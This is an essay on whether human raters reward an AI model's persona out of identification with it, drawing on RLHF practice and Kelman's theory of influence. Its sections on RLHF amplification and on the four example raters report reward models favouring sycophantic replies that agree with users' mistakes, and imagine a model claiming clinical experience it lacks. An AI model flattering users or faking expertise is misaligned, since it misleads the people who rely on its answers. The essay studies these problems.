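# Referent Power and Human Feedback on AI: Do Raters Reward a Model's Persona Because They Identify With It?

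## How people's ratings of AI answers are collected and used

Preference feedback is people's judgement of which of two AI answers is better, or of how good a single answer is. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect it in bulk. They use it to train models to give answers like the ones people liked, and to rank competing models. They want raters, meaning anyone whose judgement they collect, to assess the quality of the answer, but raters may also respond to its tone, its manner and the name often attached to it. Referent power is social psychologists' term for influence that works because a person identifies with or admires its source. Whether it explains any part of these ratings depends first on what raters see and what developers do with their votes.

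Human raters no longer supply all of this feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the main training method, describes how AI models took over much of the judging once they became reliable enough. But the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Choosing and scoring

Developers mostly train on comparisons in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won.

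Raters can instead score one answer by itself. On a typical scale of 1 to 5, in Lambert's example, a 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. A single number covers all of these qualities, so the score doesn't show whether a rater took off a point for a factual error or for a cold tone. The thumbs up and thumbs down buttons in chatbot products are a scoring scale with two values.

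Comparing answers is popular because people find it easier than scoring them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparison for their public voting site because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback Forensics* that picking the friendlier of two replies may be simpler than inventing a friendliness score that stays consistent over thousands of them. However, a winning answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both can be wrong.

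### Who rates, and what they see

Paid annotators produce much of the training data. Developers usually hire them through specialist vendors, who work from long instruction documents and deliver the judgements in weekly batches. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, stress that this is managed work, often done by crowdworkers or contractors, and that pay, selection and task design all affect the labels.

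How much annotators see of a model's character depends on the rating job. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how Meta collects ratings for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators receive the character's name, traits and instructions together with the conversation so far, then rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. Some judge the last reply in somebody else's conversation, while others chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it comes. In a separate task, they mildly provoke the character and mark replies that violate its description. These raters know the persona in detail because judging it is part of their work, but they are not shown which underlying model wrote each reply.

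Comparison sites collect votes from volunteers. On the best known site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. According to Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Arena currently assigns the two models at random and reveals their names only after the vote. The visitor can pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both. In their sample of about 128,000 comparisons, 17% of votes were ties and 15% rejected both answers. Visitors can continue chatting with both models before they vote, but they share no history with the models beyond that conversation. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or company by name. A regular visitor may still recognise a familiar style, which a keyword filter cannot prevent.

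Product users know which assistant they are talking to because they see its brand on the screen, and they may have used it for months. They usually rate one answer without another to compare it with. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 of them collected feedback, most often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When they tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether a thumb rated the text just generated or the whole feature. The sample was small, but the ambiguity matters here because when users rate the whole feature, their general feeling about the assistant can be recorded as a rating of a single answer.

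The timing of thumbs ratings also distorts them. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users often give no rating when a character asks a clarifying question and tend to give one at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common. A model that learns to predict thumbs from such data learns to favour pleasantries. Meta decided against training its characters directly on thumbs for reasons like this. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering, and listed thumbs data among the causes of the flattery.

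Any explanation of ratings based on raters' identification with a model must account for these differences. Raters who compare answers under controlled conditions have little experience with the model they are judging, and the least controlled data comes from the people who have used a model longest.

### From votes to scores

A pile of choices becomes a set of scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each competitor a hidden strength, r, and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two strengths:

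P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If the strengths are equal, the exponent is zero and each side wins half the time. If A is ahead by 0.4, e^−0.4 is about 0.67 and 1 divided by 1.67 is about 0.60, so A should win about 60% of its comparisons with B. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Analysts work backwards from the observed results to the strengths that make those results most likely. If A wins 600 votes out of 1,000 against B, the best estimate of the gap is about 0.4. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same number to every strength changes no prediction.

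A ranking such as Arena's compares whole models and gives each one a single strength. Training requires a score for every possible answer, including answers that no one has rated, so developers build a reward model. They take a language model and replace its usual output, a prediction of the next word, with a single score for the whole answer. They then show it pairs of answers that people have judged and adjust it so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the answer the rater chose. If that answer scores 0.4 higher than the other, the penalty is 0.51, and if it scores 0.4 lower, the penalty is 0.91. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model imitates the raters' judgments.

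The formula does not record why a rater chose an answer. A vote for accuracy counts the same as a vote for charm, so any feature that correlates with winning can raise the score. Developers try to guard against the obvious cases. Meta, for example, filters its comparison pairs for large differences in length or number of emojis so that the reward model does not learn to rely on those features.

### How training can enlarge a small tilt

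The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers, then build the reward model from comparisons, and finally train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the model produced in the first stage.

Careless or eccentric votes do limited damage because they err in different directions and largely cancel out. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of pairs. A reward model trained on one randomly picked vote per pair predicted the unanimous verdicts 71% of the time, as often as a reward model trained only on pairs where all three agreed. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a bias shared by many raters survives averaging, however many votes are collected, and passes into the reward model.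 They are concerned with bias caused by strain among annotators, which they present as a hypothesis still to be tested, but the statistical point applies to any shared bias, including a fondness for warm personas.

The last stage can then make the leaning larger than it was among the raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a known result about the ideal outcome of this training:

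new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose raters choose a warm version of an answer over a plain version 60% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.4, and the model starts out writing each version half the time. With β at 1, the trained model writes the warm version 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 5 the share is 88%. With β at 10 it is 98%, so the model almost never writes the plain version, even though 40% of raters preferred it.

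Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They took factual questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief, produced 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. For each of those prompts, the researchers then generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers they generated, the larger the share of kept answers that were sycophantic. On the remaining prompts, the same selection reduced that share. So training strengthens whichever tendency the reward already favours. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no real system has.

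The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations according to a reward model, far above the usual range, yet the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply because the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations. When Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, so the increase did not depend on raters liking emojis. A change in a model's style during training is therefore weak evidence on its own of what raters like.

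### Persona and content

Persona here means the stable character that a model presents through tone, self-description and manner. Content means what an answer asserts, explains or does for the user, which would stay the same if the answer were restated in another manner. Findeis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about what HTTP stands for, which several models answered correctly in quite different styles. A plain answer might be, "HTTP stands for Hypertext Transfer Protocol, the rules that browsers and web servers follow to exchange pages." A livelier one might be, "Great question! HTTP is Hypertext Transfer Protocol, the rules your browser and a web server follow to exchange pages. I love this stuff, so keep the questions coming!" A reader learns the same thing about HTTP from both, but the second also presents someone who is enthusiastic, likes the reader and wants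 to continue.

Strictly speaking, a single reply shows a rater only the model's manner. The rater needs several replies, or a description like the one Meta gives its annotators, to take that manner for a character.

Persona and content are hard to separate when an answer expresses confidence. "This plant is safe for cats" and "I think this plant is safe for cats, but I'm not certain" differ in tone, and the second speaker seems more modest, but they also give a cat owner different information. If the doubt is justified, the caveat is part of the content, and leaving it out makes the answer worse. If the model attaches the same caveat to everything, it is closer to a mannerism. Researchers draw the line in different places. Fradkin and colleagues count hedging as a feature of style and score accuracy separately. Findeis and colleagues include confident statements, admissions of uncertainty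 and even factual correctness among the personality traits they test for. Lambert doubts that style and information can be cleanly separated at all.

The distinction still works for cases like the HTTP answers, where a restatement loses nothing the user needed. Applying it to confidence and caveats also requires checking whether the expressed certainty fits the facts. Raters' preference for confident answers alone does not show that they respond to persona, since they may be treating confidence, rightly or wrongly, as evidence about the claim.

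Suppose two answers have the same content, and raters prefer one because of the persona it presents. The question is whether this preference comes from identification, meaning that raters favour the answer to establish or keep a relationship with its source that forms part of how they see themselves.

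## What referent power and identification mean

The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed referent power in 1959 as one of five bases of power. In Raven's wording, an agent has referent power over a target when the target identifies with the agent or sees the agent as a model to emulate. The agent is whoever exerts the influence, on purpose or not, and the target is whoever responds to it. The other bases include expert power, which comes from the belief that someone has relevant knowledge, and legitimate power, which comes from the belief that someone has a right to give directions.

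People can identify with someone without wanting to emulate them, or the reverse, and they can admire someone without doing either. Any of these attitudes could lead a rater to favour an answer, so a study of ratings has to distinguish between them.

### Admiration, emulation and oneness

Suppose a trainee lawyer watches a senior colleague question a witness. She may simply think he did it brilliantly. She may go further and start preparing her questions the way he does. She may also come to define herself partly in terms of him, so that she feels insulted when somebody criticises him.

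The psychologists Algoe and Haidt define admiration as a response to extraordinary skill, talent or achievement. *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion* connects admiration with learning. People who admire a skilled performer have reason to seek out what that person knows, help them in return for access to their expertise, and praise them. A high rating is a kind of praise, so a rater who admires an AI model's skill might rate its answers higher without wanting to resemble it or have a lasting relationship with it.

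Copying the colleague's method is role modelling. In *"I Identify with Her," "I Identify with Him"*, a paper on identification at work, Ashforth, Schinoff and Rogers (2016) describe role modelling as watching someone, trying out some of their attributes and rejecting others. They distinguish it from personal identification, or "perceived oneness with another individual", in which people define themselves in terms of the other person. Researchers measure personal identification by asking, for instance, whether criticism of a supervisor feels like a personal insult. People can identify with someone to different degrees, usually based on the few attributes that seem most central to that person.

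People come to identify with someone in different ways. Some feel that their sense of who they are is under threat and borrow from someone else's, as when a new employee who feels lost latches on to a confident coworker. Others feel secure but see admirable qualities in someone that they want to add to their own. Close colleagues may also grow to identify with each other, each taking on something of the other. Only this last route requires a relationship. Ashforth and colleagues cite, for example, women who drew their idea of a professional woman from Cathy Gale, a television character, including one who thought she had become Gale.

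If people can identify with a fictional character, the fact that a model is not a person does not rule out identification with its persona. Identification through closeness is harder to apply to an AI, since it requires both parties to change how they see themselves.

Researchers often confuse these concepts. Ashforth and colleagues found about forty studies that measured identification with a person in organisations, but several others that claimed to do so had asked whether the person was a role model. Davlembayeva and Papagiannidis (2026), in *Social Influence Theory*, describe a 1998 taxonomy by Levy, Collins and Nail in which "positive identification" means adopting someone's traits or mannerisms, which is closer to emulation than to oneness. The taxonomy lists attraction separately, as a favourable feeling towards the influencer that arises without conscious thought. If a questionnaire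 asked raters whether they "identify with" an assistant, those who said yes could mean any of these things.

### Kelman's three processes

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, gave identification a broader meaning and stated when its effects should appear and disappear. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) traces the theory to his doctoral research in the early 1950s. He gave seventh-grade students a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then asked them to write essays giving their own opinions. He pressed some to support the message and offered them an attractive, guaranteed reward for doing so, and he left others much freer. The students under pressure agreed more in their essays, but the freer students changed their minds more, according to separate measures of their attitudes before and after.

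That result fitted a division between saying what others want to hear and actually believing it, but Kelman came to find this division too simple. Religious converts and prisoners who had undergone "thought reform" did change their beliefs, yet the new beliefs remained separate from their other values and depended on outside support. He therefore distinguished three processes: compliance, identification and internalization.

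People comply when they accept influence to get a favourable reaction from the influencing agent, which may be a reward, approval or an escape from punishment. The agent's power comes from means control, the ability to give or withhold things the target needs. Compliance changes what people say or do but not what they privately believe, so the change appears only under surveillance, when the agent can see what the target does or is likely to find out.

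In identification, according to Kelman's (1961) *Processes of Opinion Change*, people accept influence for the sake of a satisfying relationship with the influencing agent. Kelman calls this relationship self-defining because the person's role in it is part of their self-image. The agent's power comes from attractiveness, which means having qualities that make a continued relationship particularly desirable to this person, whether or not the agent is likable. Someone who identifies with an agent sincerely believes what they have taken over, in private as well as in public, but the belief appears only when the relationship is salient. This means that something in the situation has brought the relationship to bear and the person is acting within the role that goes with it. The person need not be aware that this has happened.

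When people internalize an opinion, they accept it because its content fits their own values. It may help them solve a problem, or follow from something they already care about. The agent's power comes from credibility, meaning that the agent seems likely both to know the truth and to tell it. Once people have internalized the opinion, they no longer need the agent to sustain it. The opinion comes up whenever those values are relevant, although competing values may outweigh it.

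Suppose a doctor tells a patient to eat less salt. If the patient merely complies, he avoids salt in hospital, where the nurses can see his plate. If he identifies with the doctor, he avoids it when he is thinking of himself as this doctor's patient, perhaps in the weeks around an appointment, whether or not anyone is watching. If he internalizes the advice because he wants to stay well and finds the reasoning sound, he follows it on holiday too, and may adapt it, for example by giving up crisps but still eating olives.

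| | Compliance | Identification | Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's main concern | How others will react | A relationship or role that anchors their sense of self | Acting in line with their own values |
| Source of the agent's power | Means control | Attractiveness | Credibility |
| How the agent brings the response about | By limiting the person's choices | By making clear what the role requires | By showing a better path to something the person values |
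| When the change shows itself | Under surveillance | When the relationship is salient | When the values are relevant |
| When the person gives it up | When it stops bringing social rewards | When it stops serving the relationship | When it stops serving the values |

Kelman did not rank these processes by strength. An attractive agent may have much more influence than a credible one. He also stressed that the processes rarely occur in pure form. The doctor in the example controls prescriptions, knows medicine and may be someone whose good opinion the patient values, so all three processes could operate in one consultation.

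Kelman also recognized that people can internalize attitudes for bad reasons. His example is an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit an irrational view of the world. The content of the attitudes persuades this person, but only because their values are already distorted. How someone was influenced is therefore a separate question from whether they should have accepted the influence, and raters could internalize what an AI model told them without having a good reason for their judgement.

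### Modelling and reciprocal roles

The relationship a person seeks through identification can take two forms. In modelling, which Kelman's 1961 paper calls classical identification, the person tries to be like the agent, or even to be the agent, by saying what the agent says and believing what the agent believes. The agent has something the person lacks, such as control when the person is helpless or direction when the person is disoriented. Kelman's most extreme example is a prisoner who adopts his captors' beliefs, including their view of him, to recover an identity they have severely threatened. A more ordinary case is someone learning an occupation who imitates an established member of it. The learner copies more selectively and has only a professional identity at stake.

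In a reciprocal role relationship, each party's role refers to the other's, as with patient and doctor or two friends. The patient wants to be a good patient, not to become the doctor, and he accepts the doctor's influence because he takes that to be part of his role. Kelman expected him to accept it even when the doctor would never know, because his self-image depends on doing so. Such a relationship survives only if both parties share expectations about how each will behave. People can also identify with a group, which usually combines the two forms of identification, because a member copies how the others behave and tries to meet their expectations.

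Modelling is the form that resembles the oneness that Ashforth and colleagues describe, and they cite it when they trace their idea back to Kelman. Reciprocal roles fall largely outside their definition. These roles also fit Raven's wording only if we read "identifies with" broadly, because a patient can follow a doctor's advice without seeing the doctor as someone to emulate.

However, the reciprocal form seems more likely between a person and an AI assistant. Few users want to become a chatbot, but a user might enjoy being half of a good working partnership and feel that a partner deserves some generosity when an answer is mediocre. A questionnaire about oneness would probably not detect this form of identification.

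### The experiments on segregation and science teaching

Kelman tested the theory by varying the source of a speaker's power and checking when the resulting change of opinion appeared. In an experiment published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard one of four tape-recorded interviews about an aspect of the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The introductions and the way the speakers presented themselves made one speaker high in means control, another in attractiveness and a third in credibility. The speaker in the control condition was low in all three.

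The students then filled in three questionnaires about their attitudes. One kept the speaker salient and put the answers under the speaker's surveillance. Another kept the speaker salient but removed the surveillance. The remaining questionnaire removed both. According to Kelman's 2006 account, the results followed the pattern that the theory predicts:

| Speaker high in | Surveillance and salience | Salience only | Neither |
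|---|---|---|---|
| Means control | Change appears | Change weakens | Change weakens |
| Attractiveness | Change appears | Change appears | Change weakens |
| Credibility | Change appears | Change appears | Change appears |

Students who heard the attractive speaker agreed even when the speaker could not see their answers, so they were not just being polite. But their agreement depended on having the speaker in mind, which suggests they had not made the opinion their own.

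A simpler explanation of the same pattern is that the credible speaker may have been the most persuasive, followed by the attractive speaker and then the powerful one, with weaker effects appearing only under more favourable conditions. To rule this out, we would need to know that the three speakers changed opinions by similar amounts on the questionnaire with both surveillance and salience. Kelman's review gives the direction of the results but not their sizes.

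Kelman's 1960 experiment partly answers this worry, because it examined the kind of attitude people ended up with as well as when they expressed it. Participants listened to a recording that promoted a new programme of science education. A control group heard only the basic message. One expanded version, intended to produce identification, linked support for the programme with groups the listeners regarded positively, and opposition with groups they regarded negatively. The other, intended to produce internalization, explained how the programme would promote personal responsibility, an important value.

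Listeners who heard about personal responsibility depended less on how salient the communicator was when they expressed their new attitudes. Their attitudes were also more flexible and complex, and carried over more readily to other issues. People apparently accepted the same proposal in different ways, depending on why they agreed with it. But the identification here was with groups that favoured the programme, which differs from identification with a single speaker.

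Both experiments support the claim that two people can express the same opinion now but disagree once circumstances change. However, they provide only a narrow basis for broader conclusions. The 1958 students came from one population, and the topic touched their own position in American society. People may identify with someone more readily in that setting than when rating an explanation of a spreadsheet formula. Davlembayeva and Papagiannidis report that later critics doubted whether the processes of influence work alike across cultures, and criticized the lack of detail in the theory about the situation in which influence takes place.

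Kelman also built the original theory around "a one-time and one-way persuasive communication" because he planned to test it that way, although he knew that people in a conversation influence each other. In the 1958 study, the relationship with the speaker rested on only one recorded interview, which is very different from talking to the same assistant every day for months.

Kelman extended the theory to longer relationships, including group psychotherapy and visits by foreign students and professionals to the United States. He used it there mostly to organise his observations. He did not design the studies of foreign visitors to test the theory, and by his own account he never pursued the systematic programme of experiments that its propositions required.

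Rating an answer also differs from adopting an opinion. Kelman's participants reported their views on segregation or science teaching, and the speakers were trying to change those views. A rater reports how good an answer is, and answers seldom include an appeal for a high rating. The theory can be extended to this case because Kelman allowed for unintended influence, but he measured attitudes to the issue rather than ratings of the speaker's performance.

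### Why identification is not just careless thinking

Later research on persuasion has often focused on how hard the audience thinks. Dual-process models hold that people weigh the arguments when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as how likable the speaker seems. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had people read a message from a likable or an unlikable communicator who gave either two arguments or six. Among readers who expected to discuss the topic at a later session, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the communicator's likability made no difference.

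Kelman wrote that his processes do not match up clearly with dual-process models. He was distinguishing ways in which a target relates to an agent, and the amount of thought can vary within each, so identification need not be careless, nor internalization careful. A student may go over a teacher's arguments line by line out of devotion, while someone else may internalize a slogan in seconds because it suits what they already value. If hurried raters responded more to an AI model's charm than patient raters did, that would fit a dual-process account, but it would not show whether any of them identified with the model.

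Critics find the same gap in Kelman's theory. As Davlembayeva and Papagiannidis recount, they argue that it covers a wide range of responses to influence but explains too little about what goes on in people's minds while they take in a message. The criticism seems fair, because the theory predicts when people will show a change of opinion but explains much less about how they read an argument.

Kelman saw a closer match between identification and social identity theory, which explains influence through the groups that people feel they belong to. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* describes a study in that tradition, the BBC Prison Study, in which researchers randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners in a specially built prison. The men acted as members of their group only to the extent that they actively identified with it, and this identification helped the prisoners challenge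 the guards. Evidently, putting people in a role is not enough to make them care about it. Similarly, someone who uses an assistant every day is a user, but that may not matter to their sense of who they are.

### The salience prediction

The easiest part of Kelman's theory to falsify is its prediction about salience. If people adopt an opinion because they identify with an agent, the opinion should weaken when nothing reminds them of the relationship and recover when something does. If they adopt it because the agent is credible, and then make it their own, it should remain stable in both cases as long as the relevant values bear on the issue.

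Researchers can easily confuse a loss of salience with the passing of time, and the effects of credibility can also fade with time. One well-known demonstration compared people who believed that a text came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, with people who believed that it came from a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. The textbook page *Persuasion and attitude change* reports that the source made a big difference at first, but after a month the two groups held similar attitudes and people could no longer name the source. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, because a message from a distrusted source seems to gain force once people forget where it came from. Kelman and Carl Hovland replicated the effect in 1953, though it later proved hard to reproduce.

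More recent work also treats the effect of credibility as partly short-lived. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, summarised in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, put the advantage of a credible source at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations when researchers measured attitudes straight after the message. The advantage varied with the delay before measurement, among other things. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes an experiment designed on the assumption that 45 minutes of unrelated tasks would be enough for the immediate effects of credibility to disappear.

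These findings show that an opinion can fade without identification playing any part, but they do not directly contradict Kelman. Someone who agrees only because an expert said so has not yet fitted the claim into their own values, so Kelman would not count that as internalization. The sleeper effect also concerns the gap between two groups, which can close because agreement with the distrusted message rises while agreement with the trusted one stays the same.

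A fair test therefore has to vary how salient the relationship is while keeping the delay the same, and it has to include both a credible source and an attractive one. If Kelman is right, agreement with the attractive source will drop when people aren't thinking about the relationship and return when they are reminded of it, while opinions they internalized from the credible source will last without a reminder.

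## Telling identification apart from expertise, authority and liking

A rater may favour an answer because its source seems to know the subject, which is expert power, or seems to have a right to direct them, which is legitimate power. Neither requires identification, which is wanting to resemble the source or maintain a relationship with it. We therefore need to know what else could have produced a rating before we attribute it to identification.

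### Expertise and authority

Expert power overlaps with what Kelman called credibility, but credibility also requires trust. A car buyer may be sure that a salesman understands engines but still doubt his advice, because the salesman wants to sell a car. Similarly, a rater may think a model is well informed but suspect that it gives people the answers they want to hear.

A model's manner can create expert power. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people taking advice from several AI systems, cites earlier research in which a human voice and confident wording led people to see an AI as a more reliable source of information. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links visible step-by-step reasoning to people's tendency to credit the model with superior knowledge and defer to it. A preference for a confident persona may therefore reflect expert power rather than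 identification.

Kelman explains legitimate power through obligation. People usually respond to influence according to their preferences, even if they only want to avoid punishment. But when they accept that someone has a right to make a demand, they comply because they feel they must. The standard case is an employee following a manager's instruction. Kelman also includes someone who keeps a promise or returns a favour when asked.

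French and Raven listed legitimate power as a separate base of power. Kelman disagreed because he thought legitimacy could accompany compliance, identification or internalization. Three citizens may all accept the government's right to make laws, but one obeys a law because of the penalties, another because that is what a good citizen does, and the third because the law protects something they value. On this view, a sense of obligation does not rule out identification, since it may come from a role the person cares about.

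In preference feedback, the developer has the clearest legitimate power. Annotators follow the developer's instructions because it is their job. If the developer tells them to reward a warm tone, they will do so regardless of how they feel about the model. An assistant rarely claims a right to direct anyone, but it may still benefit when users feel obliged to it. A user who has had hours of free help might feel they owe it a thumbs up.

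### Warranted influence

Influence is warranted when it gives the rater a good reason for the judgement. French, Raven and Kelman classified influence by why people yield to it, which leaves open whether they should. For example, a quack and a competent doctor can have equal expert power over the same patient.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) adopts a definition of epistemic authority with two conditions. Someone is an epistemic authority for you on a subject if you believe they are able and willing to help you reach the truth about it, and if they really are in a much better position to know than you are. Expert power requires only a belief of this kind, so a quack with a false air of expertise has expert power, but it is unwarranted because the quack doesn't meet the second condition.

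Philosophers disagree about how much weight a real authority deserves. Some hold that its verdict should replace your own reasons, because if it is more reliable than you, mixing in your own opinion will only make you wrong more often. Lange objects that an AI system may not have considered something the user knows, and that it may give few of the signs, such as hesitation, by which people notice that an expert is out of their depth. Lange recommends adding the system's output to one's own reasons. Users should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back in any of these circumstances:

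- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider.

A voter on a blind comparison site has little way to check a model's expertise. They don't know which model wrote the answer, so they can't consult its record. They can use their own knowledge and look at the other answer, whose reliability is equally unknown. An expert tone is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, unless the answer also gives reasons the voter can check. Someone who has used the same assistant for tax questions for a year, and has seen it turn out right, has better grounds for trusting it, at least about tax. But long use also gives people more opportunity to identify with the assistant, which makes it harder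 to separate identification from trust based on its record.

Referent power can also have some justification. Suppose a user admires an assistant and wants to be as honest as it is, because it has often admitted its mistakes and has usually been right when it said it was sure. When she prefers its cautious answer to a rival's breezy one, the honesty she admires is also evidence that the caution is warranted. But the justification comes from the assistant's record, not from her attachment. If an update made the assistant less honest and she stayed attached, it would keep its influence over her without that justification.

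### Liking and praise

Researchers who study audiences distinguish identification from a parasocial relationship, which is a one-sided bond with a media figure. *Seeing others suffer and enjoying it?* uses a definition in which people identify with a character when they imagine taking on that character's identity, goals and perspective. In a parasocial relationship, the figure remains someone else, whom the viewer likes or dislikes fairly consistently. The viewer can feel sympathy for the figure only in a parasocial relationship, because sympathy requires seeing the figure as a separate person.

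This definition of identification is narrower than Kelman's. A user who takes pride in being an assistant's loyal partner still sees the assistant as separate from himself, so an audience researcher would call the bond parasocial. Kelman could call it identification, because being a good partner is part of how this user sees himself. A user who merely finds the assistant pleasant doesn't define himself by the relationship.

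Questionnaires can separate liking someone from wanting to be like them, although the two often go together. Tolbert and Drogos (2019), in *Tweens’ Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers*, surveyed 161 American children aged 9 to 12 about their favourite YouTube personality. One scale measured the children's bond with that person, using items such as "I like my favorite YouTuber", and the other measured their wish to be more like them. Children who found their favourite funny scored higher on both scales, while those who found their favourite smart scored higher only on the wish to be like them. The survey can't show what caused these attachments, and children's feelings about celebrities may differ from adults' feelings about software. But the result suggests that the wish to emulate someone can depend partly on their apparent ability, which is also the basis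 of expert power.

*Referent Power*, an introductory article from the consultancy The Decision Lab, describes a similar problem with charisma, which some researchers had treated as a form of referent or expert power. A 1995 study by Jeffrey Kudisch and colleagues concluded that charisma was distinct from both, and that it predicted employees' satisfaction with their supervisors better than either. A rater who calls an assistant charismatic therefore does not necessarily identify with it.

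Praise works more like a reward. Reward power is the ability to influence people by giving them something they want, and most people want to hear that their essay is good. People prefer computers that flatter them, according to research summarised in *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*. A rater who responds to flattery need not care who it comes from. But if a writer is unmoved by compliments from strangers and delighted by one from her old tutor, she cares about her relationship with the tutor, and identification may be involved.

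Reward power fits this case imperfectly, because a rater has usually received the praise before voting and can't earn more of it with the vote. The praise may have put them in a good mood, or they may feel they owe the model something, which is closer to Kelman's example of returning a favour. The rater may not know which. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant had become more confident but could not tell whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through personal problems with it.

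### Four raters

A rater asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Both answers warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and recommend asking a pharmacist. The rater prefers the one with a doctor-like voice, which begins, "In my clinical experience".

The most likely explanation is expert power, which is unwarranted here because the model has no clinical experience. If the same answer had also explained which tablets cause the most trouble, that content would have given the rater a good reason to prefer it. Legitimate power may also play a part, since many people treat what a doctor tells them as an order.

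We could tell the rater that the same model wrote both answers. If they preferred one because they took its voice as a sign of greater knowledge, their preference should weaken. If it doesn't weaken, they might just find the voice soothing, or they might be taking on the role of a good patient, which would be a form of identification.

**A witty assistant.** Another rater reads two explanations of compound interest that contain the same facts. She prefers the one with dry jokes because she wishes she could write like that.

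This is the closest of the four cases to referent power in Raven's sense, because she sees the assistant as something to emulate. Kelman would also require that emulating it matter to her sense of who she is. Her admiration gives her no reason to think the explanation is more accurate, though it would be relevant if she had been asked which explanation was more enjoyable to read.

A rater who just likes jokes would be as happy with any equally funny model. One who identifies with this assistant should still favour it when its jokes aren't funny, and she may start to value its other habits too. A single vote wouldn't distinguish between the two raters.

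A third rater believes that cold weather causes colds, and prefers the answer that says so. If the model changed its answer to suit him, this is sycophancy. The rater influenced the model, whereas referent power would require the model to influence the rater.

His vote may not involve social power. People judge accuracy by what they already believe, so an answer that repeats his mistake will look correct to him even if he has no feelings about its source. The vote is unwarranted because the belief is wrong. Another rater might prefer an answer that shares his belief because the belief is correct.

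Sycophancy may nevertheless help a model acquire referent power later. The Decision Lab describes a 1976 experiment by Paul Busch and David Wilson in which 187 male business students completed an attitude survey and saw a salesman's answers to the same survey. When the answers mostly matched their own, the students found the salesman more trustworthy and more persuasive. Busch and Wilson called this high referent power, but they had varied only how far the salesman agreed with the student. A model that adapts its opinions to each user could gain the same advantage with all of them.

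*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers some support for this. For three weeks, 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. The shift was statistically linked to users feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and being in a better mood, but not to their becoming more certain of their opinions. An agreeable model can apparently become more important to people without seeming better informed, though feeling understood by someone is not the same as identifying with them.

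People can also see themselves in a model's words without the model being sycophantic. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined AI-written text meant to help people see their negative thoughts differently. Users' responses depended on how well the new perspective fitted their values and how attainable it seemed. The text had to disagree with what the user had just said while still sounding like something they could believe, whereas a sycophantic model would have endorsed the negative thoughts. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested chatbots modelled on their own users. Many participants found the advice close to what they would have done themselves, which made them more receptive to it.

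**A kind tone after a death.** The last rater has just lost her mother and asks how to tell her employer. Both answers suggest whom to contact, what to say and how to ask about leave. She prefers the kinder answer, which opens with brief condolences and offers a short message she can send without having to think about it, to the other, which reads like a staff handbook.

Here manner is part of the quality she asked for. A grieving person has good reason to want gentleness, and a human adviser who answered her like a handbook would have done the job badly. We don't need identification to explain her preference. A developer who trained away all effects of tone as bias would make the model worse at answering her.

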